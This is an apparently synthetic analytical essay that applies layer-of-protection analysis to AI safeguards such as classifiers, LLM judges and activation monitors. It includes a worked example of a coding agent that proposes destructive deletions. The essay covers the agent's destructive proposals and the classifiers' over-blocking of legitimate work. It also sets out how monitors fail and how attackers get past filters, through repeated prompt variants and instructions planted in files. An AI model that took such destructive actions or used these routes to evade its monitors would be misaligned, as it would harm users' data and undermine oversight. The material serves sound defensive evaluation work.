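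Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Widening the margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more legitimate ones. At launch the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm.

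An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users the safeguards affect most. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93 to 56 per cent. Even after the August update, Anthropic sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet rely on Fable 5 for research. For Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin. Its improved classifiers still gave fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though more than Opus 5's, and Anthropic had found no sign of a critical-severity jailbreak.

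### What each filter is for

To pass LOPA's specificity test, a layer must be there to prevent an identified hazardous event. Filters can pass it more easily than critics with general instructions, because a filter's developers have to decide what to label as harmful before training starts. That choice also affects how much the filter disrupts ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues trained two filters with the same method. The filter for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent on ordinary traffic, while the filter for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

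Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published detailed lists of what the classifiers should and should not stop:

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
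| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, routine IT administration | Allow |
| Outside the filter's scope | Scams without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets | Leave to other safeguards, if any |

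An analyst can use the lists to match a filter to a scenario. If a criminal asks for ransomware, the cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block the request, so their test results are relevant. If a criminal asks for a fraudulent letter with no malware attached, those classifiers don't count as protection, however long experts have tried and failed to break them. Another classifier may cover that case, but the analyst would have to name it and find its own miss rate.

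The coding agent's deletion of "old_exports" involves no malware, intruder or disguise, and it looks like the routine IT administration on the benign list. A classifier that let the command through would be working as intended, so its PFD for this scenario is close to 1. The list of protected folders would protect the firm better here, though it would be useless against ransomware requests.

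## Whether a layer's failure rate can be tested and audited

The list of protected folders protects "old_exports" only if the agent's commands go through the filter that reads the list. If an engineer switches the filter off because it keeps blocking a legitimate migration, then forgets to switch it back on, the filter catches nothing, but its past test results are unchanged. Someone who accepts that a filter is independent of the base model may therefore still doubt that anyone can establish its probability of failure on demand (PFD) and keep that figure accurate, a problem industrial plants have also had with relief valves.

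### What belongs to the layer

The guidance credits a relief valve with a factor of only 10, because crews had left nearby block valves closed 1 to 4 per cent of the time. According to Bridges and colleagues, a site can claim a higher factor if independent audits prove that its crews leave block valves closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time. It can also do so by making the mistake harder to commit, for example with twin relief valves behind a three-way valve that always leaves one path open, or with position switches that prevent start-up until the block valves are open.

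A layer includes everything that can disable it. Bridges and colleagues have found this the hardest rule to teach. The standards for safety instrumented systems include only the instruments, which leaves out errors by people, such as an operator forgetting to take the system out of bypass or a technician miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. Counting these errors can lower a system's grade from one that represents a risk reduction factor of 1,000 or more to one that represents a factor between 10 and 100.

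For an output filter, the wider boundary takes in the code that calls the classifier, the rule for time-outs, the off switch, and any route by which a command can reach the server without passing the filter. If u is the share of demands that arrive while the filter is out of action, and m is its miss rate when it is working, then

PFD = u + (1 − u) × m

A filter that misses 1 per cent of harmful commands when it is working, but is out of action for 3 per cent of them, has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.04. It therefore cuts the number of harmful commands that get through by a factor of 25, instead of the 100 it would achieve if it were always working. Better training can't raise that factor above 33 while the filter is still out of action for 3 per cent of harmful commands.

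### How many trials a PFD takes

Bridges and colleagues also complain of sites that claim better figures than the handbook's on the strength of too little operating history. A software team can run trials much faster than a plant accumulates years, and the number it needs follows from a short calculation. If a layer's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent harmful cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than p, the team needs enough cases to push that chance down to 5 per cent:

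n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If the layer misses nothing during the test, showing a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 takes roughly 30, 300 or 3,000 trials. Any miss raises the number required.

| PFD to establish | Credit | Trials with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

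The first row is harder than it looks because the trials for a second layer have to be harmful commands that got past the first. In Yang's test, Opus missed 7 of the 75 actions that had got past the rule layer, or 9.3 per cent. With so few trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate is about 17 per cent, which supports a factor of 6 rather than the tenfold credit that the observed rate seems just low enough to earn.

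By the same arithmetic, a team can test three layers separately for a PFD of 0.1 with 29 trials each, 87 in all. If it assumes the layers fail independently, it can multiply the results to get 0.001. Without that assumption, it needs 2,995 trials of the assembled stack to establish the same figure, so the assumption in effect replaces about 2,900 trials.

The trials also have to be independent of one another. Thirty rewordings of one deletion command are closer to one trial than to thirty, because a classifier that misses the first will probably miss the rest. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, had too few independent trials when testing monitors that read an agent's internal activations. In one experiment with a browser agent, the test runs alone yielded 2,237 scores, but the data for setting the alarm threshold contained only 23 usable independent task templates. Limiting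 false alarms to 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires 29 templates, and limiting them to 5 per cent requires 59. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not report the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

An analyst also cannot convert AUROC, the summary score researchers often report for a monitor, into a probability of failure on demand (PFD). AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, so it measures average ranking rather than the miss rate at a particular threshold. In another of Gao's experiments, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt when its threshold was strict enough to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, a setting an operator might choose.

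### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods turn this kind of sampling into a rule for choosing a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, conformal risk control (CRC), in a system called CRC Monitor. A separate model scores the safety of the output as the base model generates it, and code raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The main experiments limit false alarms, but an appendix gives a version that limits misses, as a PFD requires.

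To use that version, a team collects n unsafe outputs and counts, for each possible threshold, the number k that would never have set off the alarm. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest miss rate it will accept. For an ε of 0.1, nine unsafe outputs with no misses are enough, since (0 + 1)/(9 + 1) is 0.1. That is a third of the 29 in the table, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of outputs the team might have collected, and the team has only one set, which may have been a lucky one. Nine trials without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 28 per cent. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, in which the limit holds for all but a chosen small share of possible sets. An analyst who wants a PFD for one particular filter should use that one, and pay for it in extra cases.

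Neither version guarantees that the monitor is any good. If the safety score carries little information, the rule can still meet the limit on misses by flagging nearly everything. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives results for thresholds set to allow 20 per cent false alarms. In one collection, where the scoring model had been trained for the job, the monitor caught almost 99.5 per cent of harmful outputs. In another, where the scoring model had not been trained for the job, it caught 32 per cent of harmful conversations. The same method therefore reduced the harmful material that got through by a factor of about 200 in the first collection and about 1.5 in the second.

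Both versions assume that the calibration cases and the cases in use are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. This assumption can fail even when no one is trying to break it. Gao calibrated a monitor on 100 independent cases from a benchmark in which agents meet malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, setting the threshold to keep false alarms under 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. On new tasks from the same benchmark, with the code and threshold unchanged, the monitor gave false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7 per cent), and a combined monitor reached 20 per cent. Gao puts the chance of so many alarms at about 0.2 per cent if the two sets of cases had come from one distribution. These results concern false alarms, but a shift in the tasks can invalidate a limit on misses in the same way.

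### When somebody chooses the inputs

Trials support a PFD only if they are representative of the demands the layer will face, and an attacker tries to make those demands different. Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 harmful prompts drawn at random. If an attacker's program tries 720 versions of a request, as the search by Alotaibi and Ahmed did, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one gets through, assuming the misses are independent. The attacker can then send that version again, and the filter will miss it every time, which the 2,995 successful trials did not help predict.

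Neither a larger random sample nor a conformal threshold solves this, because the attacker breaks the assumption behind both. Schirmer and colleagues list poor robustness to attack among the weaknesses their monitor inherits from its scoring model, and Gao says the guarantees for activation monitors do not cover adversaries.

Testers can still use part of the arithmetic if they count attackers instead of prompts, because a miss rate per prompt has no clear meaning when the attacker decides how many prompts to send. In Anthropic's early test of its Constitutional Classifiers, none of about 183 people found a universal jailbreak. If those people were independent and typical of future attackers, the formula would put the share of attackers who succeed below 1.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Both conditions are doubtful. Attackers exchange tips, later ones have better tools, and a person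 who fails in a week may succeed in a year. The figure also covers only that version of the classifiers, which refused too much to be usable. Still, other testers could check whether fewer than 2 per cent of similar people succeed in the same amount of time.

The coding agent's mistake with the folder involves no attacker, so the ordinary calculation is much more reliable in that case. But the firm has trouble finding enough harmful proposals in its own agent's logs to test the filter on.

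### Which model answered

Even a well-sampled test gives a false PFD if it tests a different layer from the one in use. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge and sent the actions in 112 batches, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal, and two more left some trace in the transcript. The other 36 showed up only in a field that records which model served each call, so a team that did not store that field would have missed them.

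The substitutions were also far from random. Opus 4.8 judged 79 per cent of the harmful actions in the collection covering cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, but only 32 per cent of those in the rule layer's own tuning set. Yang had decided in advance to keep only the majority version's answers, expecting substitutions to be rare. That rule would have discarded half of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang dropped it and reported the change.

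Changing the critic's model version can greatly change the layer's credit. With requests for human review counted as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, missed 21 when Yang fixed the version on every call, and 38 in an older set of results. Someone who upgraded the critic but kept the old PFD would claim a credit of at least 14, when the new model's miss rate supports only about 6.

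The miss rate can still vary when the model version is fixed. Opus 4.8 missed 48 of the actions in the older results and 72 in the newer ones. A tenfold credit allows 56 misses, so the same recorded version passes on the older results and fails on the newer ones. The instructions and batch sizes differed between the two sets, and nobody logged the serving model in the older one, so an unnoticed substitution is possible there too. When Yang sent actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, about one verdict in ten changed. A critic's PFD therefore applies to a specific combination of model version, prompt, batch size and anything else the surrounding software includes in the model's input.

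### What counts as a catch

Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether a judge's request for human review counted as a catch. In all five, counting it as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if those count as catches, which gives a factor of 70, and 9.8 per cent if they count as misses, which gives a factor of 10. When added as a fourth judge to the three Claude models, it seemed to catch 21 extra actions, but it had only requested review for 8 of them.

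Neither count is right for every firm, because the answer depends on the person who receives the request. If a is the share of harmful actions the critic allows outright, e the share it passes to a person, and h the share of those that the person wrongly approves, then

PFD = a + e × h

For GPT-5.5, a is 0.014 and e is 0.084. The PFD is 0.023 if a careful reviewer wrongly approves one in ten, and 0.056 if a tired one approves half. If the software lets an action through when nobody replies in time, h should also include those cases.

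The reviewer is then part of the layer and has to be tested too, like the block valve next to the relief valve. Bridges and colleagues find that most companies test their instruments but have no programme for testing people's responses to critical alarms. Their rule that an analyst may credit each work group only once per scenario also applies here, so an administrator who asked the agent to delete the exports is a poor choice to approve the deletion.

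### Who marks the test

Most tests of a safety layer require a judgment on whether each response was harmful, and researchers usually use another language model as the grader. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked how consistent their grader was by comparing 6,474 pairs of identical calls. The scores differed in 17.6 per cent of the pairs, and the verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7 per cent, even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable.

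Noise of that size can't account for the guard classifier's success against their main attack, but it makes tests of small PFDs unreliable. A team that needs 299 trials without a miss can pass or fail because of a single wrong label.

The grader's refusals were a larger source of error than its inconsistency. It refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, presumably because they were the most objectionable. A second grader found that 167 of the 240 were successful attacks. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the refusals as failed attacks, as a carelessly written script would, they would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

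A person also labelled 618 responses, chosen mainly because the automated graders had been inconclusive or had refused to grade them. The person counted 494 as successful attacks, while the graders counted 402. Using the person's labels instead raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. The only annotator was also an author, so this is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. It suggests that automated grading makes layers look somewhat more effective than they are.

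### Logs, versions and retests

These problems are cheap to prevent if the firm keeps the right records from the start, and nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The model version that answered each call | A critic that is not the one the firm tested |
| The whole prompt, including text that the software added | Changes in wording, batch size or background notes |
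| The layer's verdict and what the code then did | Time-outs that let actions through, and "review" counted as a block |
| The reviewer's decision and how long it took | Requests that nobody read |
| Every period when the layer was off or bypassed | The share u in the formula for the PFD |
| Each test label, with the grader's version and all its votes | Unstable marking and refusals to judge |

Alotaibi and Ahmed's own remedy for the last row is sensible. They had the grader judge each distinct response five times, took the majority verdict, and gave identical responses the same label.

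Version control then means checking the version as well as recording it. The code that calls the critic can compare the version that produced the response with the version the firm tested, and hold the action if they differ. A provider's short name for a model isn't enough for this check. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times, and every response came from a model called "deepseek-v4-flash".

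A firm needs to retest a layer whenever it changes the base model, the critic, the prompt, the threshold or an earlier layer. A tenfold credit requires at least 29 fresh cases without a miss, which is manageable if the cases exist. A hundredfold credit requires at least 299, so a firm that updates its models every month may be able to maintain only the tenfold credit.

Some evidence of a layer's failure rate comes from ordinary operation. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss when a hazard reaches the last one or two protection layers, or when somebody finds a layer in a failed state. They think a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for each actual loss, and estimate that the industry reports about 2. In a software stack, the filter can log every harmful command it stops, and each entry is a command that the critic missed.

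Harmful commands that get past every layer leave no such entry. If one command in 10,000 is harmful and the stack misses one in 20 of those, a reviewer who reads 1,000 approved commands will almost certainly find nothing wrong and learn almost nothing about the PFD. The firm has to insert harmful commands into a safe copy of the system and count how many get through, much as a plant tests a shutdown valve without waiting for an emergency. If the firm's measured failure rate is worse than the published figure, it should use its own. Bridges and colleagues say the same of a relief valve that is found faulty every time it is removed for inspection.

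### Outside auditors

A firm that tests its own safeguards has an interest in the result, and there is still little agreement on what an outsider should check. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models. It makes seven recommendations towards a standard, partly to make evaluations comparable across companies.

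*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out a five-step procedure. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time, gathers evidence that they suffice, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants third parties either to collect some of the evidence or to assess what the developer collected. Most of this resembles LOPA, especially the attention to upkeep. But the evidence may come from tests of the whole set of safeguards or of single components, so a developer can follow the guidance without learning how often its layers fail together. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds a worked example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

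OpenAI's proposals for safety cases concern the training of its models more than the products its customers use, but several address the problems above. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the guidelines call for records of the agents' interactions that nobody can alter afterwards. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, so an unanswered "review" defaults to the safe outcome. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the argument. Discovering a flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines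 into practice when it published them.

Developers have also begun to review how well they monitor their internal agents. OpenAI, for instance, has replayed past incidents with new safeguards in place.

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the audits are annual, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days. OpenAI has announced its support for two California bills,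 SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors, which would help create the profession such laws need.

An Illinois audit will not necessarily produce a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law's requirements for a developer's safety framework, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. If the framework commits the developer only to maintaining several layers of safeguards, an auditor can simply confirm that the layers exist. If it commits the developer to a named filter that misses no more than one in ten of a stated kind of harmful request, the auditor can ask for the test cases, the logs and the filter version that produced the results. The law also leaves out most of the firms that build their own stacks around another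 company's model, such as the one whose agent deletes "old_exports". Such a firm would have to hire an auditor voluntarily, or wait for a customer or an insurer to insist on one.

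## How much risk reduction to credit in a worked example

An operator who has tested a stack can use the results to estimate how many harmful actions will get through in a year. This example uses a coding agent that sometimes proposes a destructive action, such as deleting a folder with no backup. The miss rates come from Yang's test of a rule layer and several language-model judges on 560 harmful actions. All other inputs are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

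| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions the agent proposes | 50 a year | Assumption |
| Executed actions the operator tolerates | 0.5 a year | Assumption |
| Base model | Unrelated to the judges | Assumption |
| Difficulty of the agent's proposals | Same as Yang's test actions | Assumption |
| After a block | The agent doesn't try again | Assumption |
| After a request for human review | The reviewer stops the action | Assumption |
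| Time out of service | None | Assumption |
| Missed by Claude Haiku | 59 of 560 | Yang |
| Missed by Claude Opus | 59 of 560 | Yang |
| Missed by both Haiku and Opus | 29 of 560 | Yang |
| Missed by the rule layer | 75 of 560 | Yang |
| Missed by both the rule layer and Opus | 7 of 560 | Yang |

Reducing 50 proposals to 0.5 executed actions requires a risk reduction factor of 100, so the stack must miss no more than 1 per cent of proposals. In Yang's test, that would mean missing at most 5 of the 560 actions.

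### One judge, two judges, and a judge with rules

Opus alone would let through 50 × 59/560, or about 5.3 actions a year. Adding Haiku and multiplying the two miss rates would predict 50 × (59/560)², or 0.56. The pair's measured miss rate gives 50 × 29/560, or 2.6. Adding the second judge therefore reduces missed actions by a factor of 2, compared with the factor of 9.5 that multiplication predicts.

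Rounding can hide the problem. LOPA rounds to powers of ten, so each judge's miss rate of 10.5 per cent becomes a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. The result is then 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which exactly meets the target. The operator would approve the two judges and then see about five times as many destructive actions as it had agreed to tolerate.

Replacing Haiku with the rule layer lowers the figure to 50 × 7/560, or about 0.6 a year. The rule layer has a higher miss rate than Haiku, yet the new stack lets through only a quarter as many actions. It still falls slightly short of the target. The estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only seven joint misses. At the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, the stack would let through about 1.3 actions a year.

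### The beta factor of two judges

The beta factor is the share of one layer's failures whose cause also disables the other, and it allows a comparison with industrial hardware. For Haiku and Opus it is about 0.46, but given the sampling error in the 29 joint misses alone, it could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, put the usual beta factor for well-designed redundant equipment at about 0.01 to 0.10. They treat 0.05 as realistic, 0.20 as a sign of poor separation and 0.50 as a stress test. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a scoring method by Humphreys, in which an engineer grades a system from A to E on eight factors, adds up the points and divides by 51,000 to get the beta factor. A system with the worst grade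 on all eight gets 0.3.

The table gives the result for two layers that each miss 10.5 per cent of the 50 proposals, for different beta factors.

| Beta factor | What it describes | Executed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent layers | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | Realistic redundant equipment | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | Poorly separated equipment | 1.4 |
| 0.30 | Worst possible score on Humphreys' method | 1.9 |
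| 0.46 | Haiku and Opus | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | Stress test | 2.8 |

The two judges thus overlap about as much as engineers assume for hardware in a stress test. The comparison is rough, because the judges' overlap may not come from a single shared cause. The hardware figures also have a firmer basis. For instance, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its figures on operating experience, while the judges' figure comes from one set of test cases.

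Even with better judges, a shared cause could still account for most joint failures. If two layers each miss a share p of cases and have a small beta factor β, they fail together in about p² of cases by chance and βp through the shared cause. The shared cause therefore accounts for most joint failures once β exceeds p. That threshold is 0.1 if each layer misses 10 per cent of cases and 0.01 if each misses 1 per cent. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, similarly notes that even a small common cause can dominate the combined failure probability of two protective barriers at a particle accelerator.

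### The same stacks under the three positions

The number of executed actions an analyst predicts depends on which of the three positions they take. All figures in the table are executed actions per year, and the target is 0.5.

| Stack or change | Credit every layer | Credit only independent layers | Credit joint test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Haiku and Opus | 0.56 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
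| Rules and Opus | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Rules and Opus, with self-refinement | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.63 until tested |
| Rules that miss half, and Opus | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.57, from 87 cases |
| Rules and Opus, with Opus as the base model | 0.71 | 6.7 | Not tested |
| Rules and Opus, against an attacker with 20 tries | 0.71 | 0.71 | 11, if tries are independent |

A strict analyst credits only one of the two Claude judges because they come from the same company and probably share much of their training. The resulting estimate for the pair is twice the measured figure, while multiplying as if the judges were independent gives about a fifth of the measured figure. For the rule layer and Opus, the three estimates nearly agree, so an operator choosing that stack doesn't have to decide first whether the layers are independent.

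The self-refinement row is based on the loop removing 40 per cent of the agent's destructive proposals, leaving 30 a year. An analyst who multiplies by this reduction calculates that 0.42 destructive actions a year will get through, and approves the stack. If the loop removes hard and easy proposals equally, the true figure would be about 0.38, and the approval would be right. But if it removes only obvious mistakes that the rules or Opus would have blocked anyway, 0.63 a year still get through.

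In the next row, all the agent's mistakes involve cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, where Yang's rule layer missed 46 of 87 actions. Multiplying that rate by Opus's overall miss rate gives 2.8 mistakes a year that get past both layers. In the test, only one of the 87 actions did, which corresponds to 0.57 a year. Multiplying gave too high a figure because Opus did much better on these actions than on the rest. But the test is very small, so the upper confidence limit on the 0.57 is 3.1 a year. An operator who used the 0.57 figure would also be relying almost entirely on Opus.

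Adding an attacker changes the result more than any other variation. The last row assumes that someone causes all 50 proposals by planting instructions in files the agent reads, and can try 20 versions of each. If each version has a 1.25 per cent chance of getting past both layers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9875²⁰, or 22 per cent. That gives 11 executed actions a year, while the two columns based on ordinary miss rates remain at 0.71. If the attacker writes commands that match none of the rules' patterns, Opus is the only working layer, and at least one of the 20 versions would succeed about 89 per cent of the time, or 45 times a year. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict real attacks.

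### Inputs that change the decision

Estimates for industrial plants can vary much more than these. Beedle repeated the calculation for the overfilled vessel under increasingly generous assumptions about independence, equipment failure and human error. The estimated frequency of a death fell by a factor of 4,000, from 1 in 100,000 years to 1 in 400 million years, although the plant had not changed. Beedle suggests that the quality of the failure data may account for less than a tenth of the accuracy of a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and that the assumptions account for the rest.

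For the rule layer and Opus, small changes are enough to move the result across the target.

| Change | Executed per year | Meets 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | No |
| The agent makes 40 destructive proposals instead of 50 | 0.50 | Just |
| The analyst rounds both layers' PFDs to 0.1 | 0.50 | Just |
| The analyst uses the upper confidence limit | 1.3 | No |
| The code that calls both layers is off for 1% of proposals | 1.1 | No |
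| The agent gets three attempts at each action | 1.9 | No |
| GPT-5.5 replaces Opus, and reviewers wrongly approve 1 in 10 | 0.25 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 replaces Opus, and reviewers wrongly approve half | 0.54 | No |

If the layers were down 1 per cent of the time, which is less than four days a year, the outage would use up the operator's whole allowance even if they never missed anything while running. The operator could avoid this by making the agent stop whenever the checking code is unavailable.

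The last two rows depend on the reviewer. Of the 560 actions, 2 got past the rules and GPT-5.5 outright, and another 8 were stopped only by a request for review. The stack meets the target if reviewers wrongly approve no more than about 45 per cent of such actions. A reviewer who sees mostly harmless requests may start approving them without reading, so even this seemingly easy standard may not be met.

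A stack whose best estimate meets the target may still not meet it with 95 per cent confidence. With 560 test actions, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval stays below 1 per cent only if no more than one action gets past every layer. Two actions got past all five of Yang's layers, and therefore past any subset of them, so no combination of these layers can meet the target with that confidence on these cases. For all five together, the best estimate is 0.18 executed actions a year, but the upper limit is 0.64.

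The layers also block harmless work, and independence makes this worse because their false alarms rarely overlap. Opus raised false alarms on 16 of Yang's 379 harmless actions (4.2 per cent). The rule layer did so on 17 of the 246 harmless actions in the two later collections (6.9 per cent), and no judge in the main panel flagged more than one of those 17. The two rates therefore nearly add up, and the stack would interrupt roughly one harmless action in ten. If the agent's ordinary work resembled these test cases, which people wrote partly to look suspicious, its users would probably ask for a way round the checks.

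### Proposals from the judge's own model

The data don't include how often a judge misses actions that its own model would propose. This is the most serious gap, because an operator who uses Opus as both agent and judge needs that number.

Jin and colleagues found odds ratios of 2.32 to 8.53 for models judging their own errors. If these applied to Opus, which is an assumption, the expected number of executed actions would rise from 0.63 to between 1.3 and 3.1 a year. To meet the target, Opus would have to miss no more than 7.5 per cent of what the rules let through, compared with 9.3 per cent in Yang's test.

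Yang's judges also saw only the proposed action, not the conversation or the files, so the test favours actions whose danger is visible in the command itself, unlike the deletion of "old_exports".

The miss rates also leave out difficult cases. For the collection covering cloud accounts and databases, a person relabelled all 224 cases without seeing the first label, and the developers discarded the 31 on which the labels disagreed. When calculating the miss rates, Yang also left out 180 actions that called for a warning. Agents in real use will sometimes propose actions that competent people would disagree about, and judges could easily miss more of those.

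### Two published calculations

Two published calculations put numbers on whole sets of safeguards, and they treat dependence in very different ways.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* multiplies the failure rates of the safety layers in its example of an insurer's assistant facing prompt injection. For instructions typed directly by a user, it assumes that the model refuses 60 per cent, an input classifier stops 70 per cent and an output filter stops 50 per cent. The share that succeeds is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 per cent.

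For instructions hidden in a document, the same three defences leave 42 per cent. Adding a fourth, in which a model without permissions reads the document and passes only a structured summary to the model that can act, reduces that to 4.2 per cent. This tenfold reduction comes entirely from an assumed detection rate of 90 per cent. The book also estimates that the classifiers would wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

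The book labels these results as illustrative and gives three reasons they could be wrong. Layers from one model family can fail on the same input, classifiers can miss attacks in the same language, and an attack can pass through the channel between the two models. A simulation in the book agreed with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points, but it assumed the same independence, so it checks only the arithmetic. If the input classifier stopped 35 per cent instead of 70 per cent of the direct attacks that the model had failed to refuse, the share that succeeds would rise from 6 to 13 per cent. The calculation is still useful for finding attacks that only one layer can stop. In the example, unauthorised document retrieval always gets past the model and both classifiers, and only access control on the documents prevents it.

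Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds little to the risk of a large-scale attack by novices. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need. An "uplift model" then converts that time into an annual risk:

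risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over the different amounts of time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the chance of success by making each attempt take longer.

Suppose 200 novices a year attempt a project that requires 60 answers and would take 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the project takes 60 days. If half the novices would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 60, the developer can estimate, without knowing the miss rate for each prompt, that the safeguards reduce the number who finish from 100 to 20, a factor of 5.

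The testers work against most of the safeguards at once, so the measured time already includes the effect of their overlap. The developer tests account bans separately. It measures how long another team needs to get a new account and adds that time for each ban the testers would have received. This method adds hours, whereas LOPA would multiply probabilities.

The safety case also accounts for the possibility that safeguards stop working. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes them useless, and annual risk crosses the acceptable threshold three months later. The developer has promised to respond within one month, which leaves time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious.

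Clymer and colleagues' method suits projects that take weeks. They acknowledge that it is difficult to apply when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. A coding agent can delete a folder in one command, so a promise to respond within a month would not protect the files. LOPA's frequency and miss rates are a better fit for the agent's ordinary mistakes, while the time needed to get past the whole stack is more informative for a patient attacker.

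### Assigning credit step by step

An analyst could assign credit for one scenario as follows.

1. Define the cause and the harm, and have the operator set a tolerable frequency. Count how often the base model makes the harmful proposal with any self-refinement switched on, and use that count as f₀.
2. Look for a way to remove the hazard before adding layers. For Beedle's vessel, a different impeller in the feed pump would have kept the pressure too low to burst it. For the agent, the operator could keep deleted files recoverable for 30 days.
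3. List the model, evidence and code that each layer shares with the base model and with the other layers. Give no credit to a layer that may share the cause of the harmful proposal until step 4 is complete.
4. Collect harmful proposals that the base model itself made, and run them through the layers in their normal order. For each layer, count misses only among the proposals that got past the earlier ones.
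5. Calculate the miss rate of the complete stack and take its upper confidence limit. Add the time out of service, the reviewers' errors and any repeated attempts.
6. If the scenario includes an attacker, replace the miss rate with results from people who attack the complete stack, and record how many succeeded and how long they took.
7. Multiply f₀ by the result and compare it with the tolerable frequency. Record the model versions, prompts and test cases, and repeat the tests when any of them changes.

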